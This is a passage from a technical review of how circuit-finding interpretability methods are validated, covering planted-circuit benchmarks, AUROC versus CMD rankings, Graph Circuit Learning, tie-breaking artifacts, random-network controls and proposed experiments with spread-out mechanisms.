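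Tan and colleagues scored methods by both AUROC and CMD on the same 16 planted models, and the ranking depended on the measure. Among the five methods from the original InterpBench comparison, subnetwork probing on connections came fourth by average AUROC, at 0.847, but second by CMD, at 0.047. Plain EAP came third by AUROC, at 0.896, and last by CMD, at 0.168. A similar change in ranking between the planted model and GPT-2 therefore doesn't show that their computations are organized differently. *MIB* could separate the effect of the measure from that of the model by reporting CMD for its planted model too.

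The planted-circuit evidence in this comparison also comes from a single small model, with six layers of four heads each. Random scores should give an AUROC of 0.5 on average but gave 0.44, so differences of a few hundredths are weak evidence.

A researcher relying on the planted model would have picked integrated gradients on activations, which worked very well for name completion but poorly for science questions in Llama 3.1. Its CMD on those questions was 0.30 for the easier set and 0.37 for the harder one, compared with 0.11 and 0.18 for plain EAP with values from another input. The science questions are also among the behaviours for which even the best method needed larger circuits. We would expect this pattern if a planted benchmark selected methods that fail on widely spread computations, but the evidence is slight. Both poor results come from one model, and the same method did as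 well as any other on the easier questions in Gemma 2, with a CMD of 0.04.

### A method trained on planted circuits

Planted circuits could bias Graph Circuit Learning (GCL), introduced by Tan and colleagues, toward finding localized structure more directly than they could bias other circuit-finding methods, because GCL learns from them. It trains one graph neural network on many transformers whose circuits are labeled, then uses it to predict which connections belong to the circuit in a new transformer. Other methods start afresh on each network, and researchers use planted circuits only to test them or choose their settings.

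Its input for each connection includes the activations on two prompts, the information passing along the connection, and the slope of the task's error. The graph neural network then passes messages between related connections, so its score for one connection can depend on the others. Tan and colleagues motivate this with the interaction between two connections,

I = (effect of patching both) − (effect of patching the first) − (effect of patching the second).

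When heads A and B both compute s = 3, zeroing either one changes nothing, but zeroing both lowers the answer by 3, so I = 3 − 0 − 0 = 3. Methods that test connections separately can miss such pairs, while GCL could in principle learn to recognize them. But strict training discourages active duplicates in planted models, so the answer keys probably contain few examples for GCL to learn from.

Tan and colleagues trained GCL on 25 cases and tested it on 16 others. They grouped cases with similar programs or circuits and put each group entirely in the training set or the test set, so GCL couldn't succeed by recognizing a near-copy of a training case. The 25 training cases formed only seven groups. GCL's median AUROC on the test cases was 0.946, compared with 0.926 for a version without message passing. When they calculated AUROC from every threshold instead of ten circuit sizes, a different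 version of GCL performed best, and the medians were 0.945 with message passing and 0.858 without it.

With circuits no larger than the true ones, GCL had a median precision of 0.534 and a median recall of 0.462, compared with 0.381 and 0.300 without message passing. Exchanging information between connections therefore helps on planted circuits, although the researchers caution that interactions like those described above may not be the only reason.

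The training cases could bias GCL toward finding localized structure. Their circuits contain between 1 and 27 connections, in networks with 110 or 262, and no circuit includes more than about 15% of its network's connections. GCL is therefore never trained on a case where most of the network takes part. It could learn that circuits are compact, or that their connections have large effects and the rest have almost none, and then apply this to a language model where it is false.

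The loss function counteracts the crudest form of this bias. In a network with 11 circuit connections and 99 others, a graph neural network could achieve a low error by predicting that every connection is outside the circuit. GCL avoids this by giving each circuit connection a weight of 99/11 = 9. If a connection has a probability p of being in the circuit, the prediction that minimizes the weighted loss is

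9p / (9p + 1 − p),

which is already 0.5 when p is only 0.1. A researcher who kept every connection with a prediction above 0.5 would therefore tend to get a circuit that is too large. The weighting can't teach GCL what a widely spread circuit looks like, however, and Tan and colleagues chose between versions of GCL by AUROC, which doesn't test extent.

GCL's circuits preserve behaviour poorly, but ordinary ranking errors are enough to explain this without the bias. Their average CMD is 0.179, compared with 0.043 for ACDC and 0.054 for EAP with integrated gradients. The bias could also explain the poor CMD, if GCL had learned what answer keys usually look like instead of what each network uses. But plain EAP, which doesn't learn from answer keys, has almost the same CMD (0.168) and almost the same average precision, a summary of how many of a method's highest-ranked connections are correct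 (0.487, compared with 0.489 for GCL).

Tan and colleagues also adapted PGExplainer, a method for explaining graph neural networks. Their version fits a new scoring function to each transformer by trying to preserve the transformer's output. They used answer keys from other cases only to choose the method's settings. Its median AUROC was 0.950, and its CMD of 0.105 was better than GCL's. A method can therefore do as well as GCL on planted circuits without training its weights on their answer keys.

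Tan and colleagues tested GCL only on models with planted circuits and limit their conclusions to those models. Nobody knows whether it would work on naturally trained models, or whether the circuits it found there would be too small.

### Tied scores and false agreement

The way a program sorts a list of important components can also make the list seem more meaningful than it is. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (Sheng and Fu, 2026) reports an example from a comparison of circuits in different models. The models were transformers with eight layers of 128 heads, trained to predict the next step in short proofs written in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. Some were dense, and others were weight-sparse.

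One comparison measured whether a dense model and one with 75% of its weights at zero used the same heads. It took the ten heads with the most connections in each circuit and divided the number of shared heads by the number of distinct heads on the two lists. On problems that both models solved, the average overlap was 0.666, or about eight shared heads out of ten. This looks like strong evidence for one localized mechanism in both models.

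However, many heads had equal scores, and the program broke ties by taking heads in numerical order. It could therefore put the same heads on both lists just because of their numbering. When Sheng and Fu chose at random among tied heads, leaving the circuits and scores unchanged, the overlap fell to 0.028, or about half a shared head on average.

Their other comparisons show why an overlap needs a baseline. For groups of connections, the overlap between the two models was 0.163, compared with 0.155 for random groups drawn in proportion to their scores. Circuits extracted twice from the same model had an overlap of 0.78 to 0.80. But in the model with 75% of its weights at zero, random selections of the same size had an overlap of 0.75 to 0.77, because there were few groups to choose from relative to the number selected.

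The lists could identify weights that mattered in each model even when they overlapped little. In a separate analysis of individual weights, the top ten heads in the two models overlapped no more than random ones would, and ties did not cause the low overlap. Yet ablating the highest-ranked weights raised the loss more than ablating matched random weights in 16 of 18 cases.

These experiments aren't about validation on planted circuits. Sheng and Fu knew the proof rules behind each task but didn't assign them to components, so they had no known circuits to check their results against. The false positive is also different, because it consists of finding that two models share heads when they may not.

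The problem with ties applies to methods that always return a small circuit. In the model with 40 equal heads, every head in the circuit has the same score. A program that breaks ties by head number will return the same four heads every time, so the result will look stable. If it breaks ties at random, two lists of four will share only 4 × 4/40 = 0.4 heads on average, while in the model with four heads they will always share all four. Scores are seldom equal in a large model, but when they are close, random error has a similar effect to random tie-breaking. Repeating the search with random tie-breaking and new samples of prompts is therefore an easy way to detect that a short list comes from a much longer one.

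The measured size of a circuit can also depend on arbitrary choices. One of Sheng and Fu's extraction methods looks for the smallest circuit whose loss stays within a budget. They ranked models that had started reinforcement learning from different checkpoints by circuit size, and the ranking changed when the budget rose from 0.04 to 0.08. A claim that one model is more localized than another may hold only at a particular level of performance.

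### Controls on random networks

Another way to look for false positives is to apply a method to a network that has learned nothing. In 2025, Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights. An automated procedure rated how well people could explain each feature, and the scores were similar to those for features from trained transformers. A feature can therefore score highly without reflecting anything the network has learned. The scores may be similar because random layers preserve much of the structure already present in the text.

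*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, by Méloux and colleagues, treats this as a general problem. The title refers to a brain-imaging study in which a standard analysis found apparent responses to pictures of people in a dead salmon. Méloux and colleagues point to similar results for several kinds of interpretability method, including some that use causal interventions. They argue that researchers should treat an explanation as a statistical hypothesis and test it against meaningful alternatives. In an extreme case, Sutter and colleagues found that sufficiently flexible alignment maps could reach 100% interchange accuracy on name completion even in language models with random weights.

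These controls show that a method can return a convincing result where there is no learned mechanism. The danger is greatest for methods that cannot report finding nothing, such as one that always returns the top four heads, even in a random network. None of the controls compares methods validated on planted circuits with methods that were not.

Faithfulness is a poor safeguard in this situation because of how researchers normalize it. Suppose a random network prefers the right answer by 0.02 points, prefers it by 0.01 with everything ablated, and prefers it by 0.03 with only the circuit intact. The faithfulness is

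(0.03 − 0.01) / (0.02 − 0.01) = 2,

so the circuit seems to recover twice the behaviour of the network, although there was no real behaviour to recover. Researchers should therefore check the full network's performance before they calculate the ratio. In trained models that do the task well, the denominator is large and this problem largely disappears.

A random network also can't replace one that spreads its computation widely as a test case, because a method should find no circuit in the random network but many heads in the model with 40 heads. A method could pass the random-network test by comparing its scores with those from random weights, and still find only four of the 40 heads.

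## Test models whose known mechanism is spread out

To test whether a method under-reports how widely a computation is spread, researchers need a network whose mechanism is known and spread out. Several kinds of test model come close. In some, variables overlap as directions or share an MLP layer, but each variable still sits in a single component. In others, training can spread a variable over many components, but researchers know only the variable, not its location.

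### Compressing a compiled network

Lindner and colleagues used their compressed Tracr networks to study superposition in transformers that perform multi-step computations. Compression makes variables share dimensions of the residual stream, but it doesn't move computation between components, because the weights inside the heads and MLP layers stay frozen.

Suppose one head in a compiled network writes s and a second head writes nothing. If the projection turns s = 3 into (1.8, 2.4), the first head writes (1.8, 2.4), but the second still writes (0, 0), because any matrix times zero is zero. Gupta and colleagues note that components that are completely zero remain in the compressed network. To share s between the two heads, training would have to change the second head's weights.

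Compression can still cause leakage. If another variable, t, lies along (1, 0), a head that reads s by projecting onto (0.6, 0.8) also picks up 0.6t, and its output may carry a trace of t. This leakage is an error in the algorithm, and researchers have to measure its size afterwards. Compressed networks can therefore test whether a method copes with overlapping directions, but assuming one component per variable doesn't hurt a method's performance on them.

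### Several algorithms in one MLP layer

Anders and Garriga-Alonso wanted a test model with polysemantic neurons and known circuits. They used their revised version of SIIT to train transformers on several tasks at once. Each task had its own attention heads, but the circuits ran through the same MLP layers.

They wrote circuits for four tasks. One checks at every position whether the brackets so far are balanced. It counts an open bracket as +1 and a closed one as −1, and the brackets are balanced if the running total has never fallen below zero and is zero at that position. Another checks whether open brackets outnumber closed ones. The other two replace repeated tokens with a blank. Removing consecutive duplicates turns "a a b c c a" into "a _ b c _ a", while extracting unique tokens turns "a a b c c a b c" into "a _ b c _ _ _ _".

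Before combining the tasks, Anders and Garriga-Alonso trained each circuit into a transformer separately to confirm that a transformer could implement it. The balanced brackets task needed special training data because random strings are almost never balanced, so a network can reach about 99% accuracy by always answering "unbalanced". They included many balanced strings and many that break only one of the two rules. This mix also makes a swap more likely to change the answer.

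In the merged dataset, each sequence starts with a token that identifies its task, and an otherwise unused head is assigned to read it. The tasks share token numbers, so the number 2 can mean "(" in one task and "a" in another. When training swaps a sequence's task from letters to brackets, the number for "c" no longer has a meaning. The researchers replaced such tokens with a random "(" or ")", which makes the target answer partly random. Swapping only between sequences from the same task would have avoided this, but then no swap could have trained the head that reads the task token.

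Sequence length also affects how much each task counts toward the loss. If one task has 10 tokens per sequence and another has 15, the longer one contributes 60% of the loss when every token is weighted equally. For the time being, all tasks used sequences of 15 tokens.

The reported accuracies are measured on 2,000 validation sequences per circuit, so 4,000 for a model with two circuits. The same validation data could be used to stop training early, so the accuracies are a check that training succeeded, not an independent test. Accuracy also doesn't show how the MLP layer stores the tasks.

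Anders and Garriga-Alonso ran out of time to check whether any neurons had become polysemantic. The losses don't require it. If two tasks share a layer of 100 neurons, each can use its own 50, and swapping the whole layer works just as well. The researchers could have forced an overlap by assigning variables to subspaces that all involve the same few neurons, but they wanted polysemantic neurons to arise from ordinary gradient descent. They expected superposition to need either many tasks in one model or a narrow residual stream.

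Their combined high-level model may even discourage superposition. As they describe it, the model runs every task on every sequence and uses the task token only to choose which answer to output. Suppose training copies the shared MLP layer's activations from a run on a letter sequence into a bracket run. In the high-level model, those activations include the bracket task's variables for the letter sequence, even though the letter run didn't need them to produce its answer. To match the high-level model, the layer has to compute both tasks' variables on every sequence. The variables would then always occur together, which is the worst case for storing them in overlapping directions.

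The intended next step was to train sparse autoencoders on the models and compare the features with the planted variables. Anders and Garriga-Alonso noticed that if an autoencoder didn't find the expected features, the result would be hard to interpret. The autoencoder might be bad, or it might be correctly describing a network in which SIIT hadn't worked as intended.

Even with perfect swap scores, SIIT determines only which layer carries a variable, not how the layer encodes it. A variable with four values could lie along one line or have a separate direction for each value. In the second case, an autoencoder that reported four features would be right. DAS could help because it searches for a named variable. If DAS found the variable and the autoencoder didn't, the autoencoder probably missed it, although DAS can also find directions that the network doesn't normally use. A compressed Tracr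 network is a cleaner control because researchers can calculate each variable's direction from the projection.

Even if the neurons turned out to be polysemantic, each variable would still be confined to one MLP layer. These models can test whether a method separates variables within a component, but not whether it detects a variable shared across several components.

### Assigning variables to subspaces

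Gupta and colleagues proposed applying SIIT to subspaces, partly to test sparse autoencoders, but it is unclear whether anyone has trained a model this way. Such a model would remove much of the ambiguity about autoencoders, because the researchers would choose the directions themselves.

Researchers could also use a model whose known mechanism is spread out to test methods that look for subspaces without a high-level model. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) introduced such a method and used interventions to compare its subspaces with the variables in known GPT-2 small circuits. In models with about 2 billion parameters, the method found separate subspaces for knowledge from the prompt and knowledge from training. But people worked out the GPT-2 circuits by hand, so a mismatch could again come from an error in either the method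 or the circuit description.

A subspace can span the outputs of two heads, which suggests an easy way to plant a variable split between them. Suppose heads A and B write a and b, later layers use a + b, and the alignment map assigns v to the direction (1, 1)/√2 in the space of pairs (a, b). Let v be 1 for the base input and 5 for the source input. In an evenly split network, the base is (0.5, 0.5) and the source is (2.5, 2.5). Replacing the base's projection onto this direction with the source's gives (2.5, 2.5), so the answer is 5, as required.

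However, a network that keeps v entirely in A passes the same test. Its base is (1, 0) and its source is (5, 0). Swapping the projection gives (3, 2), which also adds up to 5. Swapping everything except the projection gives (3, −2), which adds up to 1, so the strictness loss is zero too. The network passes because the later layers use only the sum, which is all this assignment constrains.

Changing the high-level model works better. Researchers can replace v with two variables, v₁ = v/2 and v₂ = v/2, which the high-level model adds together, and assign v₁ to A and v₂ to B. A swap at A alone should now give 2.5 + 0.5 = 3. The evenly split network does this, while the one-head network gives 5 and has a squared error of (5 − 3)² = 4. With k heads, swapping m of them should give

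v_base + (m/k)(v_source − v_base).

In principle, researchers can therefore use ordinary SIIT to spread a variable across as many heads as they want by specifying in the algorithm how the variable is divided among them.

### Toy models for parameter decomposition

Researchers working on parameter decomposition already use test models whose mechanisms don't line up with heads, neurons or layers. VPD has two predecessors from 2025, attribution-based parameter decomposition by Braun and colleagues and stochastic parameter decomposition by Bushnaq and colleagues. In the VPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues report that such methods can recover known mechanisms in toy models, including ones that work on features in superposition, occupy several dimensions or cross architectural boundaries. Researchers have also used parameter decomposition to identify the induction heads in a transformer trained on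 a toy version of the copying task.

The earlier example of three features in two neurons shows what recovery means here. The weight matrix that writes the features to the neurons is

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Neuron 2 | 0 | 0.87 | −0.87 |

Each column is a separate mechanism. When only feature 1 is active, deleting either or both of the other columns leaves the output unchanged. Neuron 1 takes part in all three mechanisms and neuron 2 in two, so a list of important neurons would not separate the mechanisms. Singular value decomposition, a standard way to factor a matrix, would give at most two pieces because the matrix has only two rows. Parameter decomposition doesn't have this limit and can return all three columns.

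The stochastic version and VPD both divide each weight matrix separately, because storing every candidate mechanism as a full copy of the network's parameters would take too much memory. To recover a mechanism that crosses layers, someone then has to group the pieces that belong together. The stochastic version left this grouping implicit. VPD adds an explicit grouping procedure, but Bushnaq and colleagues rarely used it on their language model because they could usually interpret the pieces individually.

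These tests show that researchers can validate a method on known mechanisms without giving each one its own head or neuron. But the tests may also be biased. Superposition depends on few features being active at once, which suits methods that assume only a few pieces matter on each input, much as one-head circuits suit methods that assume few heads matter. Bushnaq and colleagues also acknowledge that one would first have to accept that larger networks have such mechanisms.

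Researchers also cannot use these answer keys directly to score a circuit-finding method, because the keys divide up weights, while the method lists components. They would first have to measure how much of each mechanism's effect passes through each head.

### A known state in an unknown place

Researchers can also generate data from a known hidden variable and train a network on it without supervising the network's internals. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (Abdullah X, 2026) did this with hidden Markov models, which move randomly between unseen states and emit a visible symbol from each one. The main process had four states and six symbols. From state 1, for example, it stayed put with probability 0.70, moved to state 2 with probability 0.20 and to state 3 with probability 0.10. Small transformers with two layers of four attention heads each learned to predict the next symbol.

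The method under test sorts residual stream activations into four clusters and uses labelled sequences to match each cluster to a state. It then counts how often the network moves between clusters on new sequences. The table gives the average KL divergence between the true and recovered transition probabilities, so lower is better. The rows differ in how clearly the symbols reveal the state.

| Symbols reveal the state | Trained network | Untrained network | Trained network, shuffled labels |
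|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly | 0.114 | 0.120 | 0.379 |
| Partly | 0.221 | 0.271 | 0.355 |
| Barely | 0.360 | 0.350 | 0.367 |

The method always returns four clusters, just as some circuit-finding methods always return a fixed number of heads. The controls help us tell when the clusters mean something. When the symbols reveal the state clearly, an untrained network does about as well as a trained one, so good recovery isn't evidence that the network has learned anything. Training improves recovery only in the middle row. In the last row, recovery is no better than with random labels.

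The last row doesn't necessarily show that the method failed. All the trained networks came within about 0.02 nats (a unit of information) per symbol of the best possible prediction. But even the best possible predictor has no access to the state, so it uses a probability for each of the four states. A network can therefore predict very well without ever entering one of four distinct internal states, and a method that reported four clear states would impose a structure that such a network lacks.

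X also replaced activations with those from other sequences. Activations from a different cluster changed the output more than activations from the same cluster. The difference in KL divergence was 0.227 when the symbols revealed the state clearly, 0.072 when they revealed it partly and 0.002 when they barely revealed it. The activations seem to come from the end of the last layer, where a swap substitutes another prediction. If so, the result shows that the clusters group similar predictions, but not that the network uses a state at an intermediate step.

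All of this concerns the whole residual stream, so it doesn't show whether one head or several supply the information about the state. Swapping individual heads in the same networks would be a natural extension. Researchers would know the variable, and ordinary training would have determined its location.

### A matched experiment

The best way to separate the effect of supervision from the bias of a method would be to compare networks that solve the same task and have the same architecture, data and initial weights. The task of computing the fraction of x's would be suitable because its answer is a number, which several heads can easily share. A transformer with two layers of eight heads would have enough spare heads, and researchers could train it in three ways:

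- SIIT assigns the average to one head in the second layer.
- SIIT assigns a quarter of the average to each of four heads in that layer.
- Training uses only the task, with no supervision of internal parts.

Researchers would repeat each kind of training from many random starting points. They would also have to include the runs in which SIIT failed, because leaving them out would bias the results toward arrangements that are easy to train into a model.

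The networks trained only on the task have no answer key, but with 16 heads there are just 2¹⁶ = 65,536 sets of heads to swap, and researchers could test them all. If eᵢ is the average size of the change in the answer when head i alone is swapped, a reasonable measure of extent is

effective number of heads = (Σ eᵢ)² / Σ eᵢ².

This gives 1 for a single head, 4 for four equal heads and 1.22 for two heads with shares of 0.9 and 0.1. The larger sets would reveal heads that matter only in combination, and repeating the test with zero ablation could reveal dormant backups. The researchers should use the size of each change rather than a yes-or-no threshold. If the base answer is 0.2 and the source answer is 0.4, swapping one of four equal heads moves the answer by exactly 0.05, the threshold used for InterpBench. If the two answers were any closer, the head would look irrelevant.

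A separate group would then run the circuit-finding methods without knowing how each network was trained. Each method would have to choose how many heads to report, from none to 16. The main score would be the number of heads reported divided by the number in the planted circuit or, for a network trained only on the task, by the effective number of heads. The group would run every method twice, once with settings chosen on separate one-head networks and once with settings chosen on a mixture of one-head and four-head networks. If a method reported only one or two heads in the four-head networks under the one-head settings, and the mixed settings corrected this, then the choice of networks used to select the settings would have caused the undercount.

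If planted circuits are a fair minimum test, any method that fails on the one-head networks will also fail on the other networks. A method that failed only on the one-head networks would be a counterexample to the worst-case argument.

Critics who think the supervision creates the localization would expect an effective number well above 1 in the networks trained only on the task. They would also expect the one-head settings to make methods report too few heads in those networks and in the four-head ones. One prediction could hold without the other. For example, ordinary training could use a single head for this task, and the methods could still be biased on a variable that really is split.

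If heads are the wrong units, the effective number of heads should vary between starting points, while a description in better units should stay much the same. DAS couldn't establish this by itself, because later layers use the sum of the heads' outputs, so one direction should work in all three kinds of network. Parameter decomposition would be more informative, but researchers would have to score it in its own units rather than in heads. If the four planted heads all read the marks for x along the same direction, one rank-one piece can cover the reading step in all of them. Parameter decomposition could then find one piece where another method finds four heads, and both results could be correct.

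An experiment on a small network with one task can't show how language models organize their computation. If the networks trained only on the task used a single head, researchers would want to repeat the experiment with several tasks competing for the same heads, or with the relevant information in several places in the input. Comparing methods on the one-head and four-head networks would still be useful, because the comparison doesn't depend on how ordinary training arranges the computation.

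Copies would need slightly different training. SIIT could train in active copies by using a high-level model that computes v twice and takes the larger value. That wouldn't work for a dormant backup, because swapping activations between ordinary inputs never triggers it. To create a backup, training would also have to include runs with the main head zeroed and reward the right answer on them.

### Fine-tuning GPT-2 into its published circuit

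Anders and Garriga-Alonso propose starting instead from a naturally trained model, GPT-2 small, and concentrating its name completion in its published circuit. With SIIT, researchers could assign the algorithm's steps to the 26 published heads and penalize any effect the other 118 heads have on the model's output for name sentences. They would also have to keep training the model on ordinary text so that it didn't lose its other abilities.

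The published circuit omits the first MLP layer, which name completion depends on, so researchers would need to add at least that layer. If they penalized its effect instead, the model would have to learn another way to supply the heads with information about the names, and much of any drop in performance could come from leaving the layer out.

As alternatives to a strictness loss, Gupta and colleagues considered either blocking the training signal outside the circuit or freezing the weights there, but neither worked as well in their small models. Rohan Gupta suggests this may be because those models had very narrow residual streams and started from random weights, so the unused components kept adding noise to the dimensions meant to carry the signal. GPT-2 small has a wider stream and starts with trained weights, so the simpler methods might do better there.

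The loss of general ability would be hard to interpret without controls, since Senthil Kumar found that ordinary fine-tuning on a narrow behaviour can raise perplexity considerably. Researchers would need to compare the result with the same amount of training without the penalty, and with training that assigns the steps to 26 randomly chosen heads from the same layers. If assigning the steps to the published heads reduces general ability much less than assigning them to random heads, GPT-2 probably already relied on the published heads for most of the task. If both reduce it by about the same amount, the published locations would have no special advantage, at least when the model's weights can be retrained.

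A small drop in performance would show that GPT-2 can do without the contributions from outside the circuit, but it could still have used them before. A large drop could have more than one cause. If name completion became less accurate, the outside components were probably contributing something that the 26 heads couldn't easily replace. If only ordinary text prediction got worse, the outside heads might be using the same weights for names and for other tasks, which would be evidence of sharing between tasks rather than of a split variable.

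Researchers could also run the circuit-finding methods on GPT-2 before and after the fine-tuning. If swaps confirmed that the computation had become much more concentrated but a method reported the same number of heads both times, that number would be a poor measure of how localized the computation was in either model.
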